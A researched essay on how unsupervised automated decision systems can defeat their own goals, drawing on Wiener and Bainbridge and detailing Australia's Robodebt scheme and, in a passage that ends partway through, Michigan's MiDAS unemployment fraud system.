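# How unsupervised automated decision systems can defeat their own purpose

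## What it means for an automated decision system to defeat its purpose

In 2015 the Australian government launched a budget measure, later known as Robodebt, that used software to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme estimated that the measure saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's bill at more than A$2.4 billion after several class actions.

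A measure meant to save money had instead lost money. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers have studied results like this for decades in benefit offices, trading floors, cockpits and insurance companies. In all these settings, software acts on its own decisions, and people notice the trouble too late or can do nothing about it.

### Systems and their supervisors

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision, or triggers an action, about a person, a transaction or a machine. It may use a fixed rule or a model learned from past data, so it need not involve artificial intelligence. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems in federal departments that range from simple deterministic rules to neural networks. It also covers partial automation, such as a system that only produces a score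 for an officer who makes the final decision. The guide excludes software that only automates a calculation or applies a criterion already fixed in law, such as a minimum age of 18. That exclusion is sensible for a directive about administrative judgment, but the definition here should include formulas, because a wrong formula connected to a payment system can do as much damage as a wrong judgment.

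Supervision is any arrangement that lets people notice and correct a system's errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate work by people who monitor a system and intervene when necessary. They point out that intervening requires both the understanding to recognize a problem and the control to correct it.

Supervision has three forms:

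- Review of each case: a person looks at every decision before it takes effect and can change it.
- Live monitoring: a person watches the system run and can stop it.
- Audit and appeal: after the fact, auditors examine past decisions and the people affected contest their own.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), it asks whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift, whether operators have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and whether auditors sample the logs of both favourable and unfavourable decisions at a defined rate, such as 10%.

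Which form of oversight matters most is debatable. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the greatest weight to real-time supervision, because only then can a person step in before the output does any harm. This seems right for irreversible actions. But a badly written rule can produce decisions that each look reasonable, with the problem visible only in the totals, so Gaube and colleagues want a separate group of people to monitor the system's aggregate behaviour over days or weeks.

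A system is unsupervised when none of these arrangements works in time to prevent the harm, even if they are documented, as they often are. In nominal review, a person signs off on the result but lacks the time, information or authority to change it. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, which in 2020 used an algorithm to standardise school grades and gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so in practice nobody outside Ofqual was supervising its use.

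### The test for a self-defeating outcome

An outcome is self-defeating when the system's stated goal is met less fully than it would have been if nobody had used the system. If G₁ measures how far the goal is met with the system and G₀ how far it is met without it, this means G₁ < G₀.

An automated decision system defeats its purpose when using it worsens the outcome it was meant to improve. This is a stricter condition than making mistakes or causing harm on the side. A spam filter that throws away one genuine message in a thousand still does its job as long as its owner spends less time on mail than before. It defeats its purpose once its owner has to search the junk folder so often that mail takes longer than it did with no filter. Similarly, a navigation app that sends commuters down a quiet residential street exposes the residents to noise, but it still achieves its goal if the drivers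 get home sooner. It defeats its purpose once it sends so many drivers down the same street that they all get home later.

A self-defeating outcome isn't necessarily worse than a side effect. It can be a minor nuisance, while a side effect can kill people even when the system meets its goal perfectly.

In this test, "without the system" usually means with the older procedure, which had clerks and errors of its own, so someone has to estimate how that procedure would have performed. The result also depends on the period measured, since a scheme can show savings for three years and then lose them all to refunds and legal costs. Finally, the test judges a system by its stated goal, which may differ from what its operators want. If a company says that its software exists to assess claims fairly, but its managers mainly want to pay out less, then software that wrongly refuses claims fails the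 test even though it may do what the managers want.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) called this sort of reversal an irony, which she defined as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, narrow this to a solution that increases the problem instead of reducing it. Their definition is closer to the test above, because a result can be the opposite of what people expected and still leave them better off.

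### Why errors grow when nobody is watching

Human officials make mistakes too, but a program can repeat one mistake in every case it decides. Suppose a benefits office employs 1,000 clerks who decide 100 claims each, and each clerk has a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. About ten clerks will misread it, and about 1,000 of the 100,000 claims will be decided wrongly. If one program replaces the clerks, and its author has the same 1% chance of misreading the rule, the average number of wrong decisions is still 1,000. But the actual number will be either zero, with a 99% chance, or 100,000, with a 1% chance.

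Statisticians call such errors correlated, meaning that if one decision is wrong, the others are probably wrong too, and in the same direction. Correlated errors do not cancel out, and they are harder to spot. If ten clerks refuse claims that 990 colleagues would have paid, a manager who compares their figures has a fair chance of noticing. A program that is wrong everywhere produces consistent figures, which look to a manager like good work.

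The outcome may also go unrecorded. A system that sends penalty letters may log only that it sent them, so a justified penalty looks the same in its records as one where the recipient paid out of fear or never opened the envelope. Some systems also apply an adverse default, a rule that treats silence or a missing document as proof against the person. Under such a rule, the system appears to find more guilty people when its letters reach fewer recipients.

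Meanwhile the system keeps acting. The number of wrong decisions is roughly

r × e × T

where r is the number of decisions per day, e the share that are wrong, and T the number of days until somebody stops or repairs the system. With 2,000 decisions a day and one in ten wrong, a fault that lasts a week produces 1,400 wrong decisions. A fault that lasts three years produces about 219,000. Review of each case lowers e. Live monitoring shortens T. Audit and appeal shorten T more slowly, but they can also undo part of the damage. For software that acts thousands of times a second, even a T of a few minutes is enormous, and a monthly audit is of little use except to establish what happened.

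The uniformity of software also makes its errors easier to correct. One correction fixes every future decision, while retraining a thousand clerks could take months and might not stick. Automation therefore has no built-in disadvantage here, provided that somebody finds the error. Relying on the system to find it is unwise. One common false assumption listed by the EDPS is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. It will do so only if its designers have built in a way to recognise such cases and pass them on.

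### A worked example: rare fraud and many accusations

Some of the worst results come from systems that look accurate. Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. This 2% is the base rate, the share of cases that have the property the system is meant to detect. The agency buys a detector that catches 90% of the wrong claims and falsely flags 5% of the correct ones.

The detector flags 18,000 of the 20,000 wrong claims. It also flags 5% of the 980,000 sound claims, which produces 49,000 false positives (sound claims flagged as wrong). In total it raises 67,000 flags, and 73% of them accuse somebody whose claim was sound.

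In symbols, with base rate b, catch rate s and false-flag rate f, the share of flags that are false is

(1 − b)f / [(1 − b)f + bs]

The share of flags that are false depends mostly on the base rate, which is the proportion of claims that are wrong. If 20% of claims were wrong, the same detector would raise 180,000 correct flags and 40,000 false ones, so only 18% of its flags would be false. If 0.2% were wrong, 97% of its flags would be false. A detector that performs well in a trial on suspicious files can therefore perform badly on the whole population, with no change in the software. Overall accuracy hides this. In the 2% example, the detector classifies 94.9% of all claims correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly.

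If a reviewer then examines every flag, clears 80% of the false ones and mistakenly clears 10% of the true ones, 9,800 false flags and 16,200 true ones remain, so 38% of the remaining accusations are false. A reviewer who approves every flag adds a signature to each accusation but doesn't reduce the number of false ones.

| | Detector alone | Reviewer examines each flag | Reviewer approves each flag |
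|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims penalised | 18,000 | 16,200 | 18,000 |
| Sound claims penalised | 49,000 | 9,800 | 49,000 |
| Share of penalties that are false | 73% | 38% | 73% |
| Wrong claims missed | 2,000 | 3,800 | 2,000 |

Most real reviewers are probably somewhere between the last two columns. A reviewer who has time to study a quarter of the files and approves the rest without studying them leaves 39,200 false flags and 17,550 true ones, so 69% of the accusations are still false. An agency could truthfully report that a human checks its decisions even if the checks barely improve them. Even the careful reviewer's 80% is an assumption. To reach it, a reviewer needs information that the detector did not have and must resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments have measured this bias in human reviewers.

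Whether such a detector defeats its purpose depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the goal is to save money, each correct penalty brings in $1,000, and each false one costs the agency c dollars in complaints, appeals and refunds. Without a reviewer, the agency earns $18 million and loses 49,000 × c, so the scheme loses money once c exceeds about $367. With the careful reviewer, and $20 of staff time per file, the threshold rises to about $1,516. But because review takes staff time and gives up 1,800 correct penalties, it makes the scheme less profitable if a false accusation costs the agency less than about $80. An agency that counts only its own expenses, and not the harm to the people it falsely accuses, can therefore easily conclude that supervision is not worthwhile.

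### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in a December 1959 lecture that people might correct machines too late. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the version published in *Science* the following May, argues against a belief he thought widespread, that machines can produce only what their makers put into them and that people can therefore intervene whenever they like.

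His objection is that machines, within their limited range, act much faster than people, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. They can criticise it in theory, but by then the criticism no longer matters.

Wiener used an example from neurology to give another reason why being able to switch off a machine is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, yet he cannot stand because he gets no signals back about his body's position. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may have full authority to switch it off but lack the information he needs to notice that he should.

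Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The system defeats its own purpose even though no component has failed and every bottle may be good. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son.

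His best-known passage joins the two halves in a conditional, though people often quote it without the first part. He writes that if we use a machine that we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". The more supervision there is, the more room a designer has to get the purpose slightly wrong, because somebody will see the bottles piling up. Without supervision, the purpose has to be right from the start, which is very hard to achieve with any written goal.

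Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had written a checkers program that learned from its own games, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel was surely right about the simple rule-based systems that account for much of the record of failures. But his reply does little to answer the example of the bottle factory, which also has no will and does exactly what its owner specified. Wiener's warning depends only on whether anyone can see the consequences of the intentions in time, not on where the intentions come from.

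### Bainbridge on the job left over

Wiener wrote about machines that outpace their supervisors, and Bainbridge, then at University College London, examined how automation affects those supervisors. She wrote mainly about process control, such as the running of chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. Designers in these industries tended to see the human operator as unreliable and to automate whatever they could. They left the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. She argued that automation can make the difficult parts of the operator's job harder by taking away the easy parts.

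The operator now has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing at the moment of taking over. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do so. Alarms also tend to go off when something unusual is happening and the plant needs an operator with above-average skill.

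Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

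Then there is a difficulty of logic, which I think is the deepest part of the paper.

A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then asks a person to check that it decides correctly. The operator cannot follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough for the job, it is hard to say whose decision to accept when the two disagree. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

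Her remedies included regular hands-on practice, simulators and better displays, but she did not think a person should always have to step in. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

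How far this applies outside control rooms depends largely on how much time people have. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. A benefits officer with an afternoon for a difficult file is in a much better position than a pilot with ten seconds, but an officer with three minutes per file is closer to the pilot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as files, databases and web services. Users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, and long use of such systems seems to wear down the skills needed to check them. Some of the evidence is early or self-reported, but it is consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

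### How the cases were chosen

The cases below come from welfare, finance, aviation, health insurance and software, and the last case concerns laws that prescribe human oversight as the remedy. Each has a stated goal and a public record that shows how the system behaved and who could have stopped it. Most are well-known failures, and some are evidence against the simple lesson that adding a person would have helped. Failures chosen this way cannot show how often automated decision systems fail, because systems that work correctly don't prompt inquiries and there is no count of all the systems in use. The record of failures is also incomplete. Bainbridge remarked that people who had collected figures on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, partly because some types of error may be reported more readily than others.

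## Australia's Robodebt scheme: a savings measure that cost money

People on income support in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit shrinks as those earnings rise. Employers tell the Australian Taxation Office what they paid each person over the year. If the tax figure is higher than the person's reports suggest, the person may have received too much benefit. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had stored a large number of these mismatches and proposed to "clean up" 860,000 of them, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Under its own protocol, the department should already have destroyed at least some of that data.

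The scheme's stated goals were to recover overpayments and save money. In 2015, ministers expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching. This account comes from the Royal Commission, as quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. The government expanded the scheme in later budgets, and its budgeted savings for 2014–15 to 2021–22 totalled A$4.772 billion.

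Before 2015, staff at Human Services reviewed mismatches by hand, and the department had legal powers to obtain a person's fortnightly salary records. Staff seldom used income averaging, which means dividing a person's total income evenly across a period and treating the average as what they earned each fortnight. When they did use it, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the average was realistic. If a recipient confirmed that she had earned the same wage all year, dividing her annual income by 26 was a reasonable shortcut.

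### From a yearly income to a debt

Robodebt turned this occasional shortcut into the standard method. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation into six people involved in the scheme, sets out the calculation, and Beach describes how the government collected the money. The process had six steps:

1. The department took a person's annual employment income from tax office data.
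2. It spread this income evenly over the fortnights of the year, or of some other set period.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, it wrote to the person and asked for an explanation.
5. If the person did not supply enough evidence, it calculated a debt as if the average were true.
6. It collected the debt by cutting future benefits, taking tax refunds or recovering money from bank accounts.

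Step 2 supplies the false accusation, and step 5 is an adverse default.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. She reports all of this truthfully. Her income for the year is A$13,000, so averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight, including the ones in which she earned nothing. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, her benefit in each of those fortnights should apparently have been lower by

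0.5 × (500 − 150) = A$175

Over 13 fortnights, this comes to A$175 × 13 = A$2,275. She owes nothing, and the department sends her a bill for A$2,275.

More generally, take someone with annual income Y who spends n fortnights on benefits without earning anything. If the benefit falls by a share t of each dollar above a threshold F, the false debt is

n × t × (Y/26 − F)

whenever the average, Y/26, is above the threshold. The false debt grows with the wage of the job the person lost. If the woman had earned A$2,000 a fortnight before losing her job, the same calculation would give A$5,525, unless her benefits for the period came to less than that.

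The next table compares her with two people who earn A$500 every fortnight of the year and, like her, receive benefits for the second half. One hides the job and the other declares it.

| | Earned per fortnight before benefits | Earned per fortnight on benefits | Reported per fortnight on benefits | Debt from averaging | Debt really owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost her job | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$0 | A$2,275 | A$0 |
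| Hid a steady job | A$500 | A$500 | A$0 | A$2,275 | A$2,275 |
| Declared a steady job | A$500 | A$500 | A$500 | A$0 | A$0 |

A woman who earned A$13,000 only while off benefits has the same records as a man who earned that amount while on benefits and hid his job. The tax office shows A$13,000 for each, and each reported no income while on benefits. The annual total can't distinguish them because it doesn't show what they earned each fortnight. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, which many people on benefits don't have. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same averaging error in its own fraud system.

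Human Services had evidence of the problem before the launch. The Attorney-General's Department records that in 2014 Human Services compared debts based on averaging with debts staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% differed. A difference can be small and can go in either direction, so this doesn't mean 95% of people would be falsely accused. But a legal debt is an exact sum, and Human Services knew its method almost never produced the correct amount.

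### What silence did to the figures

In May and June 2015, the department tested the process on 2,600 recipients in two batches. About 60% did not respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than officials had assumed when they costed the measure. Some had moved, and others were ill, lived in remote areas or could not use the online service. Under the adverse default, the department treated people who never saw the letter the same as people who had no answer to it.

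This makes the department's later statistics hard to interpret. The department announced that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt once staff or software finished the review, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. But the 80% included debts that existed only because the recipient had failed to disprove them, so neither side could reliably tell from these figures how many people had been overpaid. The true share of false positives could have been far above 20%.

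After the department revised its process in February 2017, about 48% of the people who received a first letter ended up with no debt. The two figures do not measure exactly the same thing, and the mix of people who received letters may also have changed. Still, such a large shift suggests that the outcome depended heavily on how the department ran the process, not only on what recipients had earned.

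### How many people paid

The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Beach found that in that time the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. On average, it demanded roughly A$4,100 per person and recovered nearly A$2,000 from each person who paid. The people affected were on low incomes or had been recently.

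Some of the people Robodebt unlawfully pursued had in fact been overpaid. The settlement has a category for people whose debts the department later recalculated from better information, and who turned out to owe at least as much as it had taken from them. But the scheme had no way of separating real overpayments from false ones, and the department had no legal basis for demanding repayment based on an average alone.

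The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. It also linked a third death to a letter sent in 2017 and was confident there had been others, though nobody could give a reliable count.

### Counting the loss once

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme estimated that the scheme cost A$565.195 million more than it saved, and the Attorney-General's Department notes that the government accepted this figure. The savings were about 8.5% of what successive budgets had promised. According to the outline of the commission's report, the chapter on costs covers administration, expert help, the inquiries into the scheme, the settlement of the class action and the cancellation of debts.

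The Federal Court approved that settlement in June 2021, which paid about A$112 million to people from whom the government had recovered money. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two recipients applied in 2024 to appeal against the first settlement, and the government agreed to a second one in 2025.

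Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. The government must pay up to A$548.5 million, including up to A$475 million in compensation, on top of the earlier A$112 million. Recipients who had money taken from them can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who paid nothing, or who owed what they paid, can get A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if the debt contributed materially to the death.

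| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings | +406.2 |
| Costs counted by the Royal Commission | −971.4 |
| **Net result in 2023** | **−565.2** |
| Compensation approved in 2026 (maximum) | −475.0 |
| Legal costs approved in 2026 (maximum) | −13.5 |
| Cost of administering the 2026 settlement (maximum) | −60.0 |
| **Net result with the 2026 settlement** | **about −1,114** |

The A$112 million has no separate row because the Royal Commission's costs already include the first class action. The A$35 million for the company that funded the later litigation has no row either, because it comes out of the A$475 million. The final loss may be somewhat smaller, because the administrator must return any unspent compensation to the government.

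News reports put the bill much higher, at about A$2.4 billion. The Independent breaks this down into A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts, the A$112 million and the new payout. The total is a reasonable measure of what the government had to give back or give up, but not of the loss to the budget, because the government was never entitled to the money it refunded or the unpaid debts it cancelled.

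On the 2023 figures, Robodebt therefore left the government more than half a billion dollars worse off than the old process would have, and the loss will be about twice as large once the new settlement is paid in full. Refunds and lawsuits were only part of the reason. The promised savings were out of reach well before any court became involved, because officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and the online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. The Royal Commission's estimate also excluded the wider costs to society, as the Prime Minister pointed out at the press conference published by the Department of Social Services.

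### Four years of warnings

Robodebt had many potential supervisors. Government lawyers, frontline staff, a tribunal and an ombudsman all examined some part of it, but the income averaging continued for more than four years.

The first warning came from lawyers at Social Services, a separate department responsible for welfare law. They advised in late 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015, the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the proposal would need new legislation. Within two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission, quoted by Beach, concluded that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not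 ask why the legal position had reversed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined the conduct of Morrison and five officials. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officers at Social Services while they prepared the proposal. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, for misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison and the other three officials of corrupt conduct. The Commission referred no one for prosecution because the admissible evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

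Inside Human Services, bad news rarely reached the head of the department in writing. Officials drafted a brief for her on the 2015 pilot, but according to an email that November, Withnell had said it would not go to her. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. She told her supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that the head of the department failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

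Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In the clearest decision, on 8 March 2017, tribunal member Professor Terry Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. He directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, but the department continued to average other recipients' income.

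The department could keep using the method after losing a case because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. Other recipients didn't know about the ruling, and the department didn't tell other tribunal members. If it had appealed and lost, the dispute over the method would have become public. By accepting each loss, it gave up only the debt in that case. The Attorney-General's Department reports the Royal Commission's view that individual appeals could have no real effect on a systemic failure of this size. An appeal corrects only that person's case, and people who don't know that the calculation is wrong have little reason to appeal.

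The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was better placed because he could examine the whole scheme. He opened an investigation in early 2017. Social Services officials met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. They then obtained a new opinion from one of the lawyers behind that advice, who now wrote that the department could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

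When the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging, the department at first withheld the 2014 opinion. The Ombudsman's staff learned from another file that the scheme had once needed new legislation, and asked about it. Social Services then sent both opinions and said, falsely, that Human Services had changed the process to meet the earlier concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. From then on, both departments cited his report to defend the scheme.

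The Ombudsman's report probably prolonged the scheme, because critics now had to argue against an independent finding as well as the government. He nearly corrected the record in 2019, when he drafted a section about doubts over the scheme's legality for a follow-up report. The new head of Human Services, Renée Leon, told him the legal position was "not uncertain", and he removed the section on 13 March. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised her department that a woman challenging her debt in court had good prospects of success.

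By then the departments had also let two outside reviews lapse. Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers in February 2017 and never took delivery of its critical report. Social Services paid the law firm Clayton Utz for advice on averaging, received a draft in August 2018, and left it unfinished for more than a year.

Madeleine Masterton applied to the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. The government tried to avoid a ruling in both, but the cases led it to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion. He advised on 24 September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The responsible minister learned of the advice on 29 October. On 19 November, 32 months after Carney had reached the same conclusion as the Solicitor-General, the minister announced that the department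 would stop raising debts solely from averages.

### Was this a failure of automation?

One can object that Robodebt was not an automation failure. On this view, the government adopted an unlawful rule, officials hid the problem, and the computer worked as intended. If clerks had applied the same rule with calculators, the debts would have been just as false.

The scheme's history strongly supports this objection. Robodebt was officially a manual programme for its first year, from July 2015, and the department's use of averaging increased dramatically in that period. The online system did not start until 11 July 2016. In 2017 the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, restored some human involvement by requiring a manual step before the department calculated a debt from an average. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of the debts,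 according to the Attorney-General's Department.

A person who correctly applies a wrong rule still gets the wrong answer. If a conscientious clerk were given the tax total and fortnightly reports of the woman in the example and told to divide the total by 26, he would also bill her for A$2,275. His work would be nominal review unless he had the authority and time to ask for her payslips.

A clerk who had to obtain pay records before alleging a debt would see that the woman earned nothing while she was on benefits, and would close the file. But this checking is expensive. If each case took two hours, 860,000 mismatches would need 1.72 million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work. Automation let the government pursue mismatches on this scale without first funding the checks, and the projected savings relied on this.

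The checking still had to be done, but the department passed it on to the recipients, who had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. This was harder for them than for the department, which had the legal power to require salary records. A former kitchen hand, for example, could get old payslips only if the restaurant still existed and somebody there was willing to look for them. Some of the people least able to do the work, such as those who were ill or homeless, were also the most likely to miss the letter. Carney's ruling would have moved the work back to the department.

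The objection is right about where the error came from, but it doesn't explain how the error reached so many people. Averaging had existed for years without doing much damage, because staff used it rarely and checked it against other evidence. Once automated, the scheme could accuse people with no practical limit on numbers, and the adverse default meant it didn't have to prove the accusations. The Royal Commission called the automation at the outset, which removed the human element, "a key factor in the harm it did". That seems fair if the human element means staff who looked for evidence, since having people in the process who didn't look for it helped little in the first year.

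Automation itself did not cause the harm. In July 2019, the government began to replace the old data matching with information from Single Touch Payroll, through which employers report wages to the tax office each time they pay them. With these records, software doesn't need to estimate someone's pay for each period from an annual total. An automated comparison could therefore clear an honest recipient in seconds, although people would still need a way to contest mistakes in their employers' reports.

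### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automated decisions. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under this framework, people would have a clear path to review, departments would explain their automated processes in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for their technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use.

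Of these proposals, publishing the rules would probably have made the most difference to Robodebt. People would have known that the department was averaging income, and the Royal Commission wrote that "It did not take a genius" to see that an average would be wrong for people without a steady income. A path to review already existed, but the department lost appeals without changing the scheme. An auditor with access to the files could also have repeated the department's own 2014 comparison and published the result.

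Other recommendations address the specific ways the warnings got lost. They include publishing significant first-level tribunal decisions on welfare, attaching legal advice to budget proposals and legally requiring department heads to help the Ombudsman with investigations. This duty to help matters because an audit body that relies on a department for information can be misled, as the Ombudsman was.

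The Australian Government's *Government Response* says that ministers will carry out some of the recommendations in their own way, provided that this "achieves the objective". According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which saw no need to add recommendations of its own, those on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman were in force by March 2026. The two on automation are weaker by design, since they ask the government only to "consider" a legal framework and an auditor, and a government could follow both and still decide against having either.

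## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: accusations without a reviewer

Robodebt billed people for money they did not owe. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced in October 2013, made a similar averaging error and also accused many of the people it billed of lying. MiDAS could send a claimant questions, find fraud, set a penalty and start collecting it without any employee looking at the file. The agency stopped these automatic findings in August 2015. It later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings from those 22 months and reversed about 70% of them.

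### Why Michigan wanted the system

In March 2011, Michigan's auditor general estimated that mistakes and fraud at the state's unemployment agency had cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). The agency had failed to catch overpayments as claims surged during the Great Recession. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

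MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. Its goals included better customer service and more accurate data, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). Carr also lists reducing fraud and increasing revenue as goals. These goals can conflict, since a wrongful penalty raises revenue but makes the agency's records less accurate.

The software company FAST Enterprises configured the system, and the consultancy CSG Government Solutions advised the agency and managed the project. Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued both companies. According to a 2020 ruling in that case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC*, CSG urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh. CSG also suggested averaging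 a claimant's earnings when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures.

CSG recommended that MiDAS propose decisions and an examiner review them. The agency instead built a system that could make decisions without an examiner. CSG's design also had a weakness, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software but not to agree with it.

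One of the worst rules, treating a failure to respond as fraud, was older than MiDAS. The court noted in its 2022 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* that the agency already did this before it began working with FAST.

### One claim, from flag to debt

Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, collected benefits from March to June 2014 and chose to receive the agency's messages online. The agency opened two fraud cases against her. The second, about unreported wages, went through these steps:

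1. MiDAS compared the benefits she had claimed each week with the wages her employer had reported. Cole says that it spread her quarterly wages evenly over the weeks. The agency's notice supports her, since it listed wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from 5 April to 28 June.
2. On 12 February 2015, more than seven months after her benefits ended, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and sent an email telling her to check it.
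3. She did not reply. People who used online accounts had ten days.
4. On 26 February MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. It moved her case from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds.
5. The agency demanded $4,706 in benefits and a penalty of $18,824, four times as much.
6. Cole had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS could demand payment and have her tax refunds seized, and the agency could garnish her wages if the refunds did not cover the debt.

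Cole testified that she first learned of the finding from a statement of debt around the summer of 2016. She filed for bankruptcy that October and, during the proceedings, signed a judgment admitting fraud, so her case does not prove that the software accused an innocent person. But the software's finding about her intent had no basis, because nothing in its programming could determine whether someone meant to mislead the agency.

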